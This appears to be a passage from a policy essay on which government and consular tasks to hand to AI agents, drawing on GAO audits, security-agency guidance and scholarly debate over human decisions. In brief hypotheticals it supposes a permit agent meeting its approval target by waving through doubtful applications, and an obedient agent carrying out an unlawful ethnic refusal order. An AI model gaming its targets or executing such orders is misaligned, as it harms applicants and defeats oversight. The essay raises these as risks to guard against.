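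Freedom of information requests can fill some gaps if the authority answers them. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, refused to confirm or deny that it held information about its use of generative AI, although it had already confirmed this. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* reports that a tribunal rejected the refusal. HMRC had produced no evidence that simply confirming it held the information would make fraud more likely.

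Auditors can see records that the public can't, including contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, including the Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. None of the four systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, because their policies didn't require it. Veterans Affairs, for example, had dropped a tool meant to detect suicidal thoughts in survey responses because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Staff didn't record any lessons, although the department was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention.

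Two tools at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show how a contract can limit what an agency can fix. To save time, officials bought a disaster planning tool through an existing contract, then found they couldn't require the supplier to test it after the award. For the second tool, which assessed storm damage from aerial images, they hadn't secured the rights to share its results with state and federal partners. They also noticed that this tool had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling and told the supplier, but kept no record for colleagues who might use it elsewhere. FEMA has since retired both tools.

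The 13 purchases GAO reviewed are too few to represent the whole government, and none were by the State Department. But all four agencies accepted the recommendation to start collecting lessons, and officials said that tested contract terms from other agencies would help them.

For an agent, those terms should cover what happens after an error. A supplier should have to give notice before it changes the model, keep its own logs for as long as people can appeal, hand them over quickly and help find affected cases. The contract should also settle who bears the cost. Without such terms, the passport office in the example might not learn about the update until it had cancelled the wrong passports.

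A ministry may not know that it has bought an agent. GAO describes a supplier that added a chatbot nobody had asked for to a maintenance system. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for the committees that oversee risk in UK public bodies, suggests asking whether accountability is also clear for AI inside other companies' products. If a supplier adds an agent to a case management system in a routine update, the agent may start work before anyone has been made responsible for it.

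## Which tasks should governments hand to agents?

Governments can reasonably let agents answer routine travel questions and issue simple certificates, but officials should still decide which visas to refuse and who leaves first in an evacuation. Much government work falls between these examples, and experts disagree about it. Security agencies want to start with tasks where a mistake does little harm. Supporters of faster adoption reply that people are also harmed by waiting for an overstretched office. Some scholars think people should keep making certain decisions no matter how accurate the software becomes.

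### Starting with low-risk work

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, the six cyber security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They say that until standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. An office should begin with clearly defined tasks and extend an agent's role gradually. It should also ask whether it needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. For example, a consulate that requires a second photocopy nobody reads could drop the requirement instead of using an agent to check the copies.

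The best argument for starting agents on low-stakes tasks is that nobody can predict well where they will fail. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) attributes this to a "jagged frontier", meaning that agents can do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder. An office that starts with appointment reminders finds out about such failures when they do little harm.

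Followed strictly, though, the advice would rule out using agents in most public services. Almost every case file contains personal data, so even issuing a residency certificate would not count as "non-sensitive". The agencies are experts in attacks and malfunctions, not in what happens to an applicant who waits three months because an office decided against using an agent. They also don't seem to expect strict compliance, since the same guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take.

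Current projects only partly follow the advice. The State Department tested its malware agent in a sandbox, and filing leave slips is among the lowest-risk government tasks. The Agriculture Department's plan to process fast-track environmental reviews in near real time fits the guidance less well, because a badly placed drainage scheme can flood a neighbour's land. Ukraine, which did not take part in the guidance, lets Diia.AI issue certificates. Errors in them usually do little harm, but the certificates contain personal data.

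US agencies already use AI for much more than routine office work. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before. At the Social Security Administration, 52% of uses supported services and benefits processing, and at the Justice Department, 54% supported law enforcement. Many of these systems are probably not agents, and the count predates the six agencies' guidance, so it isn't evidence that anyone ignored the advice. But a department that upgraded one of these systems to an agent would be starting with sensitive work.

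### The case for moving faster

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for adoption. It proposes that agents decide routine cases and pass only unusual ones to officials, who would supervise the agents and set their targets. An agent might, for example, process routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of Estonia, and more than 20 digital government leaders contributed to an expanded edition in October 2025 (EDRM, 2025).

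Ilves and colleagues begin their argument with how badly many offices work now. Conventional software handles standard cases, and staff process everything else by hand. An agent can read scanned letters and inconsistent databases, so an office wouldn't have to tidy all its records first. Where officials take bribes, fully logged decisions would leave less room for corruption. Ilves and colleagues also ask whether, in some fields, insisting on human review should itself need a justification. The question is fair, since reviewers miss many errors and can overturn many correct decisions.

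Their examples also show the difficulties. Their hypothetical agency, which handles 500,000 cases a year, would make about 15,000 wrong decisions a year at 97% accuracy. Another agent would have to approve 90% of building permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. It could meet that target by approving doubtful applications, and nobody may notice a breach of the standards until the house is built. Ilves and colleagues acknowledge that they are fairly optimistic about reliability, and they largely leave out AI safety and ethics.

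One question is whether people who insist on a human official should have to accept a longer wait or pay a fee. Either would mainly burden people whose cases the agent handles poorly, and they need an official most.

Slunkin (2025), a former diplomat, takes a similar view of consular work in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. Slunkin believes that well-trained AI could already handle most of the technical tasks, including certificates, visas and passports. Diplomats would still visit prisoners, bring home the dead and help people in distress. But this division groups printing a visa with refusing one, which can separate a family.

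Slunkin's example is the UK's enquiry service. He says it drafts replies for officers to approve, but its builders say it only selects prewritten answers. Slunkin also wants promotion at the State Department to depend partly on successful use of AI, which might speed up adoption but could also discourage officers from rejecting an agent's work.

In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the diplomat Pérez-Hernández proposes giving agents the preparatory work of following parallel meetings, writing morning briefings and drafting texts. Diplomats would still make political judgements, maintain relationships and take responsibility for what they send. Pérez-Hernández thinks a delegation of three could then do work that used to require fifteen people, but gives no measurements to support this.

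The New York University proposal is ambitious, but it is close to the six agencies' advice because it calls for pilots in low-stakes settings first. It also warns that if every delegation relied on similar tools, their positions might start to resemble each other, and negotiations would lose some of the disagreement that makes them productive. Pilots could easily miss this risk, because a ministry testing its own agent would see only better-written briefings.

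### The cost of waiting

Any comparison of agents with officials should include delay. Suppose a consulate issues 10,000 certificates a year and each takes ten days. An agent would issue them the same day but get 1% wrong, compared with 0.5% for officials. It would save applicants 100,000 days of waiting and produce 50 extra faulty certificates. Even if each of those took a month to correct, they would add only 1,500 days of waiting.

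Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 under pressure from residents. The city went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Ballesteros (2025), in *Learning as infrastructure*, writes that the public sector has suffered from adopting late in every earlier wave of technology.

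The argument for using an agent is weaker when an office could shorten the queue in other ways. The office should compare the agent with the best alternative, such as simpler rules, more staff or a shorter form, rather than with the current backlog.

Waits for government services may also grow if people use their own agents to apply, because applications could rise sharply. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call this "agentic flooding" in *AI and Public Administration*. A consulate that halves the time it spends on each application saves no time overall if it receives twice as many. It could limit applications by charging fees or requiring visits, but these would also keep out people who are poor or live far away.

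### Decisions that people should keep

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue for a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable the software. In their view, someone has to be accountable whenever a state exercises authority over people, and improving the model doesn't make anyone accountable. They would therefore object to an agent refusing visas even if it made fewer mistakes than any official. They don't oppose automation in general, and they say that governments also fail the public by refusing to use a system that would clearly help people.

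An official can answer for a decision without making it. The head of a visa service already answers for refusals by junior officers they have never met, and could answer for an agent's refusals too. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) takes roughly this position. It treats AI as part of an institution's structure, and says that structure can be legitimate if all the people with moral responsibility answer to elected officials. Accountability alone is therefore a stronger reason to put a named official in charge than to require a human decision in every case.

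*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient", because a government agency also owes people reasons, a chance to participate and a review. A proper reason for refusing a visa connects the law to the applicant's own circumstances. "People like you often overstay" doesn't do this because it only describes a group, though a human official who distrusts all young single applicants is generalising too.

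Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and perhaps never will be. They also think automation favours whatever is easy to count. A visa applicant's bank balance, for example, could matter more than her wish to visit her dying sister. Language models weaken this objection because they can read a letter explaining her reason for travelling, but somebody still has to decide how much weight that reason deserves. Solove and Matsumi add that people often review algorithmic output badly. If a decision belongs to an official, the official should make it instead of approving an agent's.

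Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, expects that even if engineers solve bias and opacity, machine-learning models still won't fit into the discussions through which officials learn what the public wants. Officials learn this partly by talking about cases with each other and with elected representatives, and much of what they know is practical and unwritten. For example, after an earthquake, visa officers might notice that nobody can obtain bank statements, discuss it and change their practice, while an agent that handles each file separately might refuse everyone. Frost's account is less convincing for an office where officials have two minutes per file and no time to talk.

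Democratic control is perhaps the best reason to keep people involved. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warned that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders use the state as an extension of themselves. If a minister unlawfully orders the refusal of every applicant from one ethnic group, some officials will object, leak the order or resign, whereas an agent might carry it out overnight. Officials can also obstruct lawful policies, but their independence is still a check on leaders, and accuracy scores don't measure it.

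Huq is the most direct critic of a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible justifications and finds that none supports such a right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and wider effects on society. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

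Huq would still reserve a decision for people if it involves a morally charged judgement or if there is nothing suitable to predict. The Flint tool met his conditions for using a machine because workers could dig up a pipe and check the prediction. Visa refusals often do not meet them. If an agent wrongly grants a visa, the ministry may find out when the visitor overstays, but if it wrongly refuses one, the applicant stays at home and nobody learns what she would have done.

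### Five ways to sort tasks

A government department needs a more precise criterion than "low-risk" for choosing which tasks to give an agent. The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also considers how easily someone can verify the result, how much private context the task needs and how subjective success is. It counts drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, so each step of a job needs its own classification.

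Whether to hand a task to an agent also depends on who has legal discretion over it. The design in *Law at the Speed of AI* would require an agent to stop and refer any act that a statute reserves for a particular officer. That rule is clear and software can enforce it, but many statutes were written before AI agents existed. They may reserve a trivial signature for an officer while letting any employee decide the order of an evacuation list.

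The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) weighs the potential value of tasks against their complexity. This can help a ministry avoid pilots that never expand, but it is a poor test of safety. For example, cancelling a passport is useful and simple, but doing so by mistake can harm the holder.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way for communities to steer the agents that affect them, judges agents by properties such as reversibility instead of by field. That makes sense for a consulate, because the same office issues certificates and organises evacuations. The table applies five criteria to the consulate's work.

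| Task | Can staff reverse it? | Harm if wrong | Ease of checking | Legal discretion | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a travel question | Until the traveller acts on it | Usually small, but severe in a crisis | Easy | None | Little |
| Issuing a certificate | Mostly, unless someone has relied on it | Usually moderate | Easy | Very little | Personal |
| Ranking evacuation requests | Until the transport leaves | Possibly death | Hard in the time available | Wide, often unwritten | Location and health |
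| Refusing a visa | Formally, but not the lost time | Moderate to severe | Hard | Often wide | Personal, sometimes criminal records |
| Drafting a diplomatic cable | Completely, until someone sends it | Small as a draft | Facts easy, judgement hard | None until it goes out | Often secret |

An agent can answer travel questions alone if it uses current official text. Its permissions should change when the ministry declares a crisis, because the same question about an airport becomes much more serious. The agent could still explain visa fees but hand the conversation to a human when someone asks whether to leave.

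**Certificates.** An agent can issue a certificate without prior approval if conventional software copies the facts from a register and staff check a sample. It should not be able to refuse one, because a missing record may mean that the applicant isn't entitled to the certificate or that a clerk misspelled her name.

**Evacuation requests.** An agent should suggest the order in which people are evacuated, but people should choose the rules behind it. Whether a family with small children goes before a man who needs dialysis is a question of values. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which software hides such a choice behind apparent neutrality, and says that AI should clarify what people are deciding. If 100 people request seats on a 40-seat bus, the agent could show who would be left behind under each rule. An official would then choose the rule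 and confirm the passengers.

Officials should make any decision to refuse a visa, but agents could give them more time to do it. Suppose officials spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications. If an agent approved 700 clear cases, the same staff could spend 33 minutes on each of the other 300. However, officials would know the agent had declined to approve those 300, and might treat that as a reason to refuse. If the ministry mixed in some of the clear cases without identifying them, a referral would be weaker evidence against the applicant. The ministry would also have to check whether the agent refers applicants of some nationalities to officials more often than their applications justify.

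An agent can draft a diplomatic cable if the model runs on a suitably secure network, but a diplomat should edit and send it because small differences in wording matter. Pérez-Hernández explains that "took note of" is neutral in diplomatic language, while "welcomed" implies endorsement. The diplomat should also have attended the meeting or read the sources, because a fluent draft doesn't show what the agent left out.

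### Where the criteria conflict

A single risk score would be misleading, as the example of diplomatic cables shows. Drafting a cable is completely reversible, which favours using an agent, but the content may be secret, which counts against it under the six agencies' advice. Averaging the two would make the task look moderately risky, and the ministry still wouldn't know what to do. Using each criterion to settle a different question is more useful. Sensitivity determines where the model runs and what it can read. Reversibility and severity determine whether someone must approve an action first. Ease of checking determines how much staff can rely on checking samples, and legal discretion determines who makes the decision.

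This also resolves the conflict over certificates, which are easy to check against a register but depend on its sensitive data. The ministry can keep the language model away from the register and still issue certificates automatically, as Ukraine says it does.

A decision that involves no legal discretion can also have severe consequences. If every applicant must pay a fee, software can check the payment in a second. But if the payment system fails on the day of a visa deadline, hundreds of students could lose their university places because of automatic refusals. Even a simple legal check may therefore need a person to review refusals.

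The evacuation is the hardest case because waiting for approval before an irreversible step, as is usually advised, may not be safe. If a bus must leave in ten minutes and no official is available, holding it back may be as irreversible as sending it with the wrong passengers. A ministry could decide in advance that the agent may fill the bus by an approved rule if no official answers within a set time. Officials would still make the value judgment, but months earlier and without knowing who would be waiting.
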